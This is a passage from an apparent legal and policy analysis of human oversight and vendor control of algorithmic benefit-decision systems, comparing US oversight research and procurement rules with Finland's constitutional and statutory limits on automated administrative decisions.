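Neither reading requires the government to show that the recommendation made no difference. The court in *Loomis* was reassured by the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them. That criticism is right, and it applies to any agency that buys a model to improve its decisions and then argues in court that the model was only background information.

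### What officials do when they may disagree

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so almost any human involvement avoids the restriction. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

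Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. They accept wrong advice, and the advice they reject is often correct. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Clerks in Polish job centres could override a computer's recommendations but rarely did. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. The computer recommended a profile based on the answers to 24 questions, some taken from existing records and the rest entered by a clerk who interviewed the person. According to Tarkowski, in *Poland*, official data showed that clerks changed fewer than 1% of the recommendations. Other research put the figure below 4%. Clerks had to give reasons only when they changed a recommendation,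 which made it easier to agree.

These percentages slightly understate the clerks' influence, because some clerks adjusted the answers they typed in to make the computer recommend the profile they wanted, which doesn't count as an override.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much more independent. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The screen labelled investigation mandatory for the highest-risk reports, but staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. A software fault then made some of the scores wrong, which let researchers study how staff responded to incorrect scores.

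*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of those labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They did better when the fault had made a score too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff had apparently chosen well.

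The difference between 66% and 57% is modest, and staff still investigated most of the reports that the system had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those reports probably warranted investigation anyway, because staff investigated about 45% of all reports. The study used past records, so it can't establish why staff did as well as they did. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well partly because they had heard the call, could look up the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score existed.

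Judges also disagree with software fairly often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes the first randomised field trial of risk scores, with a sample of 1,891. Judges given the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without them. Ben-Michael and Greiner analysed the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and found that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have led to worse cash bail decisions.

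In another American city, the algorithm did better than most of the judges. Between 2016 and 2020, judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, made more use of relevant facts it ignored and were less likely to be swayed by an unrelated violent case they had recently heard.

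*Man and machine* concludes that existing research does not suggest judges rely too much on these tools, which seems to contradict Green. Part of the disagreement disappears once the quality of a decision is separated from control over it. Green counts a bad override as a failure of oversight, and it does fail the defendant. But a judge who wrongly rejects a sound recommendation has still used their own power to decide. The research is therefore fairly reassuring about whether judges remain in control, even though its findings on accuracy are discouraging.

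Assuming the same of benefits officials would be risky, because judges are used to independence and normally have lawyers arguing both sides. An official who works alone through a queue of recommended denials is in a position more like the Polish clerks'.

### Experiments with newer systems

Most of that evidence comes from simple scoring tools and is several years old. Newer experiments give less reason for confidence, at least about discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

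An earlier summary by Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the advice 55% of the time. Participants therefore rejected almost half of the advice, yet they still did not filter out the bias. A court that judged these reviewers by how often they rejected advice would have rated them highly. A high override rate shows that people feel free to disagree, but not that they can recognise the fault that matters.

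Biased advice can have an even larger effect. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they had chosen candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

The way a system presents its advice can greatly affect whether people catch its errors. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used a language model to help identify which legal provision some online content violated. Some got a conventional explanation of the model's answer, while others got evaluative assistance, which sets out evidence for and against possible answers. When the model's answer was wrong, people with evaluative assistance chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often.

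In the same experiment, people coped much better with gross errors than with near misses, where the model's answer was wrong but close to the right one. Their odds of answering correctly were about ten times as high when the model's suggestion was plainly outside the subject, although this estimate is imprecise. Near misses are the greater worry in a benefits system because a model that has become slightly too strict will mostly make mistakes that look reasonable.

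There is less evidence about benefits staff. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food stamps, mentions a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. Answering a factual question is easier than deciding whether to overrule a denial. The participants in the hiring and online-content experiments also did not have to clear 15,000 files in a year.

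### What an official needs in order to disagree

An official needs time to look at more than the recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. An official who has time to read only the model's summary can check only whether it makes sense, and will miss a well-written mistake.

The official also needs the evidence itself. Allegheny's staff could compare a score with the original records, which were correct even when the fault had corrupted the score. The county's tool did not explain its scores. That may have been an advantage, because in experiments Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. The 2026 experiment suggests that reasons help if they include the case against the model's answer. Another promising method is to have the official form a preliminary view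 before seeing the recommendation.

Staff competence can be hard to maintain. The Allegheny staff had made these decisions unaided for years, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Skills can also fade when a machine does most of a task. An agency could have its staff decide some claims without the model, which would keep them in practice and provide decisions to compare with the model's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong.

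The same book says that overriding the system must not harm the careers of officials whose managers judge them by how many files they clear. Officials can also feel pressure to agree without any threat of punishment. In a natural experiment in Kentucky, judges received algorithmic bail recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright found that a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions had not changed and only the recommendation was new. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation bears less of the blame if the defendant goes on to offend.

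A benefits official who wrongly pays a claim against the model's advice has no such cover. An official who agrees with the model may also be blamed. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief also blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green argues that oversight rules encourage this, because they move responsibility from the vendors and the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. This weakens the formal reading, whose main attraction was that it put responsibility in the right place.

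Finally, the official has to act before the harm occurs. Many laws give people a right to ask for human review after a machine has decided. Green objects that the person already harmed then has to seek the review, may not know about the right or be able to use it, and can wait a long time for a remedy. A claimant who has lost the rent money is helped less by a reversal six months later than by an official who rejects the machine's decision that day. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about whether later review satisfies the Constitution in horseracing.

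### How a stricter model uses up the reviewer's time

The official at the invented agency works 1,500 hours a year, or 90,000 minutes. When the vendor's update raised denials from 12,000 to 15,000, the time available for each fell from 7.5 minutes to 6. If it takes 30 minutes to read a claimant's medical file properly, the official can read 3,000 files a year. That was a quarter of all denials before the update and is a fifth now. Reading every file would have taken four officials before the update and would now take five.

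Disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. Polish clerks had to justify a change, and Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory investigation. Suppose that the official at the invented agency can approve a denial in 4 minutes but needs 20 minutes to override one, because an override requires written reasons and a second signature. Each override then costs 16 minutes more than an approval:

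possible overrides = (90,000 − 4 × number of denials) ÷ 16.

Before the update, the official had time for at most 2,625 overrides a year. The update adds 3,000 denials, bringing the total to 15,000. Although the official's legal power is unchanged, the maximum number of overrides falls by 750, to 1,875.

An agency could hire more staff or make overrides quicker. It could also concentrate on the doubtful files, but if the vendor's model flags those files, the vendor also influences what officials review.

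### Control of one file and control of the model

Even an official with unlimited time would not control the model. Suppose the official overrides 10% of denials, both before and after the update:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Denials the model recommends | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Overrides (10%) | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Final denials | 10,800 | 13,500 |

Final denials rise by 25%, as do the model's recommended denials, but the override rate in the agency's statistics doesn't change. To bring final denials back to 10,800, the official would have to choose the right 4,200 recommended denials to override, more than twice as many as the time in the previous example allows.

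The official would first have to notice that the standard had changed, which can't be seen from a single file. Denying a claim with thin medical evidence looks reasonable whether or not last month's model would have approved it. The Allegheny staff worked around many of the wrong scores, but the fault that caused them was discovered only some time after the county introduced the tool.

A change to a formula can affect many people without changing anyone's right to override its results. In 2015 Poland's labour ministry adjusted its formula so that about 70% of unemployed people would fall into the middle profile, instead of 60%. The ministry estimated that this would affect hundreds of thousands of people. Clerks could still change any profile. A public ministry made this change, but the vendor of a hosted model could do the same.

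In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC controlled the whole telephone fund by reviewing a single decision, because the figure it set each quarter determined what every carrier paid. A benefits official who approves 15,000 separate denials, by contrast, has never approved the rule that produced them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a tool that assesses job applicants. Someone has to check whether each applicant's assessment is adequate and, as a separate task, whether the tool works properly across groups of applicants. The framework warns that failures can go undetected when there are many cases to check and limited time.

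The most direct way to control a change to the whole model is to test it before it affects anyone. The agency could run 1,000 past claims through the old and new versions. If the update newly marks 5,000 claims a year for denial and clears 2,000 others, as in the earlier example, the test should turn up about 50 new denials and 20 newly cleared claims. An official could review these 70 files in 35 hours, at half an hour each. By comparison, the agency would need 375 extra hours a year to restore the old 7.5 minutes per denial. The test would also show officials the newly cleared claims, which they never see when they review only denials.

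After reading those 70 files, the agency's leaders could decide whether the new version applies the standard they want. That would be a public decision about the rule, and it would cover all 100,000 claims.

Monitoring the overall denial rate takes less work and would soon reveal a jump from 12% to 15%. But the rate would stay the same if an update denied 5,000 people who would previously have been approved and approved 5,000 who would have been denied. In Allegheny, the share of reports that staff investigated stayed at about 45% after the county introduced the score, although the mix of reports they investigated changed.

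Testing gives the agency control only if it can act on the results. It may need to refuse the update and keep the old version running, or go back to the old version when a problem appears later. Both require the old version to still exist, and Facchini's audit of withdrawn models shows that an agency can't assume it will. Going back also doesn't help people the update has already harmed. If the agency noticed the problem after three months, it would have to reopen about 1,250 newly marked claims.

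Green would go further and require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would put the main choices before people who can be voted out. But a single approval at the start would not cover changes the vendor later makes to the model. The agency would have to repeat at least part of the process for each update that changes who gets benefits, but could exempt updates that leave every answer the same.

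Individual files still need review. A test on 1,000 past claims may include nobody like the Arkansas amputee with no "foot problems", so somebody has to read that file and be free to reject the result.

Like a right to override denials, a right to refuse updates can be meaningless in practice. If the vendor gives a few days' notice and no access to the new version, the agency has to accept or refuse a change it cannot examine, like an official who has to approve a denial without seeing the claimant's file.

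## How do other constitutions draw the line?

Finland's constitution, unlike that of the United States, has a clause on giving public tasks to private parties. The Finnish parliament has had to decide what the clause means for automated decisions and for the companies that help agencies make them. Other constitutions may draw the line elsewhere.

### Powers that no company may hold

Section 124 of the Finnish constitution allows the state to give a public administrative task to someone other than a public authority if a statute provides for it, the transfer is necessary for doing the task properly, and it does not endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good governance. However, only public authorities may perform a task "involving significant exercise of public powers", without exception.

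Finland's constitution does not define significant power, but the Supreme Administrative Court of Finland's *New elements in the organisation and functioning of the Public Administration* (2026), written for a seminar of European administrative courts, gives three examples: using force on one's own judgement, inspecting people's homes, and imposing an administrative sanction. Parliament can make narrow exceptions, such as letting a private person use force in a strictly defined place or situation where the authorities temporarily need help, or giving them limited powers to inspect living quarters on ships.

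The third example would settle much of the American dispute over horseracing penalties. If those penalties count as administrative sanctions, Finnish law would not let a private body impose them, even if an agency could review them later. The same would apply to a vendor that decided which benefit claimants had to pay a fraud penalty.

Less serious tasks can go to companies. The court mentions a telephone service for taxpayers that made no tax decisions, the issuing of cards for the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, and routine permits. But a ticket inspector's power to remove a passenger from a vehicle has to come from a statute, and an agreement with the inspector's employer is not enough.

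A decision to refuse a benefit falls somewhere between a routine permit and a penalty, and the court does not say where. *Indirect public administration*, on the government information site Suomi.fi, lists the Social Insurance Institution (Kela) among the bodies that perform public tasks without being authorities in the ordinary sense. Kela decides on many benefits, but it is a public institution with its own legal status, so its role is poor evidence that a software company could do the same.

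A statute that lets a company take on a government task must set the conditions. The agency cannot leave supervision, the company's reliability or its employees' official liability to a contract. An American agency buying a vendor's model can usually settle these matters by contract alone.

Finland's passport law shows how detailed such a statute can be. It lets the National Police Board hire a company to check the quality of finished passports and deliver them. The Board must supervise the company and any subcontractor, and employees in Finland who do this work have the same criminal liability as officials. The company must also promptly tell the Board about any change in its operations or its subcontractor's that could materially affect the work. Under the same duty, a vendor that replaced the model behind a benefits system would have to tell the agency promptly, so the agency would not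 have to discover the change through the denial rate.

The court says that under Finnish law a company should not, in principle, pass its public task on to another company. Subcontracting passport delivery was acceptable because the task was fairly technical, the subcontractor had to meet the same requirements, and the police approved it separately. If an AI vendor's work were a public task, using another developer's language model for it would raise the same problem, and the agency might have to approve both the vendor and the developer.

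Section 124 of the Finnish constitution doesn't require an official to approve everything a company does. The court reports that authorities check private parties that perform public tasks by sampling, and may look at both legality and substance. So for a minor task, the Finnish rule can be looser than the American rule of prior approval.

### The immigration computer

Much of Finland's constitutional review takes place before a bill becomes law. The Constitutional Law Committee, made up of members of parliament, hears legal experts and reports whether a bill is compatible with the constitution. If it finds a conflict, parliament has to change the bill or use a more demanding procedure. The committee's reports are not court rulings, but they cite its earlier opinions much as judgments cite precedents.

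In 2019 the government proposed to let the Immigration Service decide some cases by computer alone. The service could do this when the law did not require it to hear the applicant first, mainly to grant applications or to close those that had lapsed. It would have to publish the algorithm, and its director general would be responsible for every automated decision.

The committee, called Grundlagsutskottet in Swedish, objected to the bill in *Utlåtande GrUU 7/2019 rd* (2019). It held that a computer is unsuitable for decisions that call for wide discretion, though it did not oppose automation itself. The bill did not make clear which decisions it covered. The committee would have let the service automatically grant requests that affected nobody else. For any other automated decision, the bill would have to list situations in which officials had no discretion.

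The committee's objection to the director general's role bears more directly on the American debate. Section 118 of the constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and people they have wronged can seek damages or have them prosecuted. The director general ran the whole service and would have had no direct control over individual automated decisions. The committee called this arrangement imaginary and contrived, and thought the bill wrongly implied that nobody else could be responsible. It required automated procedures to be closely supervised and open to legal checking, with responsibility traceable to the officials who had actually done the work.

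The committee therefore did not think it was enough to have an identifiable person to hold responsible, which is the main appeal of a formal override right. Judge McMahon reasoned similarly about the chairman's signature in the humanities grants case, but the committee could see the problem in the text of the bill.

The committee based these limits on the constitution's guarantees of good administration, legality and official responsibility. It did not use section 124 when it discussed automation, and had no reason to, since the Immigration Service would have been making its own decisions. The limits would therefore apply even to a system that public employees built and ran entirely by themselves. Finland treats handing a decision to a machine and handing a task to a company as separate constitutional problems.

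The committee recommended deleting the clause and asked the government to prepare general legislation instead of proposing rules one agency at a time. It also said that the European Union's data protection law was not a sufficient basis for automating public decisions. That law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, but lets member states authorise them with suitable safeguards. The law protects personal data, and the committee wanted rules that also protected good administration.

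### Rules that a person has written

In Finland, the Tax Administration was already making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, and Kela was making about 200,000 on matters such as stopping or adjusting basic unemployment allowance. Officials who oversee the legality of government action had concluded that both agencies' procedures lacked the necessary legal basis.

The Finnish government's general bill reached committee in 2022. Parliament's Administration Committee (Förvaltningsutskottet) revised it in *Betänkande FvUB 39/2022 rd* (2022), which gives the fullest account of the rules. Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* (2022) records that parliament passed the bill, adding a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act.

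An agency may let a computer decide a case if the case requires no individual judgement, or if an official or another person handling it has already made any necessary judgement. Suppose a benefit requires an income below a fixed limit and sufficient medical evidence. The computer could apply the income limit, but a person would have to assess the evidence before the computer could combine the two answers and issue the decision.

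The computer must follow processing rules, which the law defines as rules that a natural person has written in advance to guide the automated processing. The Administration Committee explained that this excludes self-learning AI in practice. A vendor might not solve the problem by offering a trained model that no longer changes, because software worked out the model's weights from data, and it is hard to describe those weights as rules that a person wrote.

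People affected by an automated decision must be able to ask the agency, free of charge, to reconsider it, unless the computer granted what they wanted and nobody else was involved. A computer may not decide that request. The agency must also state in the decision that it was made automatically.

The Constitutional Law Committee reviewed the bill in Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd* (2022), which it signed in January 2023. It noted that the draft wording would allow automation whenever the agency had decided beforehand that no individual judgement was necessary. The agency could be wrong about that and still comply. The Administration Committee said it had changed the wording to make clear that the case itself must not require such judgement. The Constitutional Law Committee also warned that the duty to act proportionately can require attention to individual circumstances even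 in cases that look very clear.

### Approving a change to the system

An agency must make a formal decision before it introduces an automated procedure. The decision states the reasons, the rules that apply, the documents relied on, the planned starting date and who made it. These documents describe the processing rules and explain how the agency will avoid discrimination, investigate cases sufficiently and give reasons. A named person must check that their contents are lawful before approving them.

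The agency must make a new decision when a change to the procedure affects the conditions for introducing it, or when those conditions change, for example because the law is amended. The Administration Committee's examples include changes to how the agency hears people, gives reasons or handles reconsideration. Minor and technical changes to the rules, such as correcting a technical fault or adjusting amounts to an index each year, do not need a new decision.

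It is therefore very important who decides whether a change is technical, and the Finnish scheme leaves that decision to the agency. The agency must ask the supplier to repair a technical fault. If the fault is in the content, the agency may have to change the processing rules, update the documents or make a fresh decision to introduce the system.

Applied to the updates discussed earlier, the scheme would probably work like this:

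| Change | Probable treatment in Finland |
|---|---|
| The vendor fixes a program that read monthly income as weekly income | A technical repair, with no new decision to introduce the system |
| The vendor starts counting a missing document against the claimant | A change of rule, which a person must write and the agency must approve; it needs a new introduction decision if it affects the conditions for using the system |
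| The vendor retrains a model that issues denials by itself | Unlawful even before the retraining, because no person wrote the model's rules |
| The vendor retrains a model that recommends denials to an official | Outside the chapter, if the official reviews and approves each denial |

The last row shows a serious gap, because the new chapter covers only decisions that no natural person reviews and approves. The Administration Committee said that officials preparing a case may use AI as long as it does not make the final decision. If the invented benefits agency were in Finland, the vendor's update would add as many denials and leave the official as little time for each. General duties to investigate cases and give reasons would apply, but the rules about human authors and introduction decisions would not.

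The Constitutional Law Committee recognized part of this problem. It noted that agencies also use automation to investigate cases and to choose which ones a person should examine, and asked whether those stages needed rules too. The Administration Committee saw no urgent need for such rules. The justice ministry has since begun a study of AI in administrative procedure, with an interim report due by the end of 2026 (Oikeusministeriö 2025). The ministry will consider whether to propose legislation only after the study is finished.

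The Administration Committee also removed several safeguards from the government's draft because it thought they would burden agencies too much. Agencies no longer had to number the versions of their documents, and could check quality in ways other than testing the system. They must still be able to show which processing rules decided a particular case and when a person took part. An agency probably could not do this for long without tracking versions.

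### When a company tests or repairs the system

Section 124 did come up in the general bill, in a draft clause that would have let an agency give a company supporting tasks in testing an automated procedure and correcting technical faults. The company would have needed sufficient technical means and knowledge, and its employees would have had the same criminal liability as officials. The Constitutional Law Committee had no objection, and remarked that the clause might also limit which supporting tasks an agency could hand over.

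The Administration Committee deleted the clause anyway. It had already reduced the agency's duty from testing and repairing the system to making sure that somebody did so properly. The committee reasoned that since the agency no longer had to do the technical work itself, there was no public task to transfer. An agency could buy testing as an expert service, provided that it commissioned and supervised the work and kept final responsibility for quality. Like any expert opinion, a private tester's report would not bind the agency, which would have to reach its own conclusion. The committee took the same view of technical repairs.

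This is very close to the American subordination test, which concerns who keeps the final say, even though this constitution expressly bans private power. The first question under Section 124 is whether something is a public task. For software, where a vendor is most likely to be involved, the Administration Committee answered that question largely by looking at whether the agency supervised the company and made the final decision.

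The committee's answer is convincing for a test report that the agency's staff can read and question, but less so when the company knows far more than the agency. Elsewhere in its report, the committee counted it as an advantage that agencies would not have to acquire the expertise to carry out technical data-quality measures themselves. An agency without that expertise can still be legally responsible for its own conclusion, but it may have little choice except to adopt the company's. Finland's requirement that a person write the rules reduces this danger for fully automated decisions, because officials can read a written rule even if they cannot read code.

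The new chapter does not regulate how agencies buy or develop information systems. The Administration Committee thought a general law should leave them wide freedom in this. Mulligan and Bamberger's objection to American procurement would therefore apply in Finland too, except that a Finnish agency must write down the rules before it lets the system decide cases.

### What parliament could change

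Only some of these protections are constitutional, namely Section 124 and the guarantees the Constitutional Law Committee relied on when it ruled out automating decisions that need wide discretion. The definition of processing rules, the introduction decision and the exemption for technical changes are statutory, so Parliament could replace them with other safeguards that met the constitution's requirements. It could perhaps also allow some uses of trained models in final decisions if officials controlled them closely enough.

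The government is already reconsidering its rules on chatbots that give advice. The law that parliament passed with the general scheme required agencies to make sure in advance that a chatbot's information was correct, so in practice an agency had to write the content or at least check and supervise it. That is difficult with a language model, which composes a new answer each time. Regeringen's *RP 106/2026 rd* (2026), a government bill intended to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards, would promote the use of AI for advice. Agencies would have to make sure that the advice was lawful before they introduced the system, and monitor the system while it was in use.

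Continuous monitoring suits a changing model better than a single check at the start. But advice does not decide anyone's rights, and the bill would not let a chatbot do so. For decisions, Finnish law still starts from the kind of power involved. If a private company had imposed a penalty, an American court would go on to consider what an agency could do about it. Finnish law would not let the company impose the penalty at all, even if an official could reverse it the same day.

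## How would a court judge a vendor-run system, and which contract terms would matter?

Finnish agencies must follow a statute on automated decisions, whereas American agencies settle most of the same matters in contracts. A court judging a vendor-run system would therefore have to read the contract closely. The White House's budget office (OMB) and the General Services Administration (GSA) tell federal agencies a good deal about what to put in these contracts.

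### What federal buyers must ask for

OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025, M-25-21 on using it and M-25-22 on buying it. In M-25-21, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding who gets a benefit, who keeps it or who has claimed it fraudulently. An agency can't avoid the high-impact label just by having a person check the output.

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and whoever accepts the risk must sign for it. If the vendor won't reveal its model, the agency can test it by submitting cases and examining the answers. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for changes, keep suitable human oversight, and offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An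 agency that doesn't comply must stop using the AI, although its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

M-25-21 also defines a "significant modification", an update that changes the AI's impact so much that earlier tests or documents would mislead people. In its impact assessment, the agency must explain how it will reassess the system after such an update. An update that raised denials from 12,000 to 15,000 would almost certainly qualify, but the agency would have to know about the update to reassess the system.

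The buying memorandum, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, is where a duty to tell the agency would belong. It covers contracts whose bidding opened at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, and later renewals of older contracts. Some of its terms are mandatory and some are only suggestions:

| Subject | What the contract should contain | Strength |
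|---|---|---|
| Testing | The agency can evaluate the system regularly, using test data the vendor can't see, and the vendor gives it enough access and time | Required |
| Agency data | The vendor may not train commercial models on non-public data without explicit consent | Required |
| Portability | Protection against dependence on one vendor, for example through rights to move data and models elsewhere | Required |
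| New versions | The vendor meets performance standards before deploying a new version, or goes back to the old one if the new one fails | Encouraged |
| New features | The vendor gives notice before adding them | Agencies "should consider" it |

An agency could therefore meet every mandatory term and still have no right to refuse an update. But M-25-22 tells agencies to make sure that the components needed to run and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary, and an agency could cite that instruction when it asks a vendor to keep an old version running.

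GSA has gone further for large language models. Its contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or finishes a formal rulemaking. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. The final clause applies only where a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. It would not cover an ordinary statistical fraud score. Where the clause applies, it generally overrides conflicting terms of service.

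*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that, under the GSA clause, a vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The government may run its own assessments and may suspend use of the model at any time. The technology blogger Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause also pairs notice of a model change with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer.

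The seven-day duty fits a benefits system badly. A vendor that makes its model stricter about medical evidence may sincerely believe the new version is more accurate, and so have nothing to report. The deadline also causes problems whether notice comes before or after the update. If the hypothetical agency learned of the update seven days after it took effect, the new version would already have marked for denial about 96 people whom the old one would have approved (5,000 ÷ 52). If the agency learned of it seven days before, its one official would have about 29 working hours that week but would need 35 hours to read the 70 changed files from a test on 1,000 past claims.

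Agencies may also struggle to negotiate anything better. SmallGovCon's *OMB Continues Push for Commercial Products and Services* (2026) reports that OMB pressed them again in April 2026 to buy commercial products and services. A company that sells the same hosted model to everyone has little reason to keep an old version running for one customer. OMB's other recent demands on vendors are mostly about content. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to ensure that their language-model contracts would require compliance with the administration's principles on bias. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must also ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy and may ask about modifications by third parties.

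### Two state laws

Connecticut's Public Act 23-16, passed in 2023, requires the state to publish a list of the AI systems its agencies use. The list includes each system's vendor and whether the system makes decisions independently or only supports them. An agency may not start using a system until it has assessed whether the system would discriminate unlawfully, and the state must keep assessing systems already in use.

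Under Washington State's facial recognition law, which also requires "meaningful human review", an agency must require its vendor to provide a technical means of independently testing the service for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. The agency must also test the service in operational conditions before relying on it for decisions with legal effects.

Both laws would help a claimant find out what an agency is using, but neither expressly requires a vendor to get approval before changing a model.

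### When the vendor limits the government

A vendor's terms can also restrict what the government does with a model. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) gives this demand as background to GSA's clause. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".

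The Pentagon argued that a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with military operations is a risk, and that officials should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Anthropic argued that a company may decline to sell for some purposes, and that the government was punishing it for saying so publicly.

Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another. On 27 August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the label, the order to agencies, and a ban on military contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying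 Claude*).

But the Pentagon had applied the label under two statutes, and a challenge under one of them goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, where the case was separate and narrower (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, the court accepted that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could disrupt essential operations. The D.C. Circuit cannot overturn Lin's order. Anthropic was weighing its options in late September.

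A refusal to sell is hard to call a private use of public power, because the government can buy from someone else. But GSA's early draft clause would have barred an AI system from refusing requests under the vendor's own policies. GSA dropped that provision in June, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), another Wiley alert.

The benefits agency's vendor might protect claimants by forbidding customers to deny benefits without human review, but it might also withdraw its service in the middle of the year. An agency with no other way to process 100,000 claims would find it hard to reject anything the vendor proposed, so portability terms matter for control as well as for price.

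### Three contracts for the benefits agency

Suppose that the invented benefits agency is federal, that its statute says the agency "shall determine" who is eligible and doesn't mention vendors, and that the vendor charges a flat fee. The agency could sign any of these contracts:

- Under the **fixed contract**, no denial takes effect until an official approves it, and the vendor can't change the model until the agency accepts the new version.
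- Under the **open contract**, denials take effect at once unless an official later reverses them, and the vendor updates the model whenever it likes.
- Under the **silent contract**, an official approves each denial, but the vendor updates the model without telling the agency.

No court has decided a case like any of them, so the answers below are predictions.

| Question | Fixed | Open | Silent | Main precedent |
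|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agency have authority to outsource? | Probably | Probably not | More likely than not | *United States Telecom* |
| Is the vendor private? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | *Lebron* |
| Is the vendor subordinate? | Very likely | Depends on the court | Probably, but this is the least certain answer | *Consumers' Research*, and *Black* and *Alpine* for later review |
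| Is the update lawful? | Very likely | Probably not | Probably not | *Rettig* and *Fox* |
| Does the agency give due process? | Probably | Probably not, for people losing an existing benefit | Only if it can reconstruct the decision | *Eldridge* and *Houston Federation of Teachers* |

### Authority and private status

*United States Telecom* lets an agency take outside advice if the agency makes the final decision itself. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., but other courts have found it persuasive. Under the fixed contract, the vendor's role looks like advice, and the main danger is that a judge would call the official's approval a rubber stamp.

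An agency's own instructions can make that danger worse. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes SweetREX, an AI tool that DOGE used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. Staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify their disagreement in writing. If the benefits agency adopted a similar rule and allowed seven and a half minutes for each file, it would have trouble arguing that the model was only advisory.

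Under the open contract, the vendor's model issues a binding denial without anyone at the agency making a determination. The agency could argue that "the agency" may act through a computer, as it acts through its staff. That argument is plausible if officials chose the model's rules, but much weaker if a company can change them at will. A general power to sign contracts is also poor evidence that Congress agreed to such an arrangement.

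The silent contract is a closer case. An official decides each claim, as the statute's text requires, but may be applying a standard that nobody at the agency chose.

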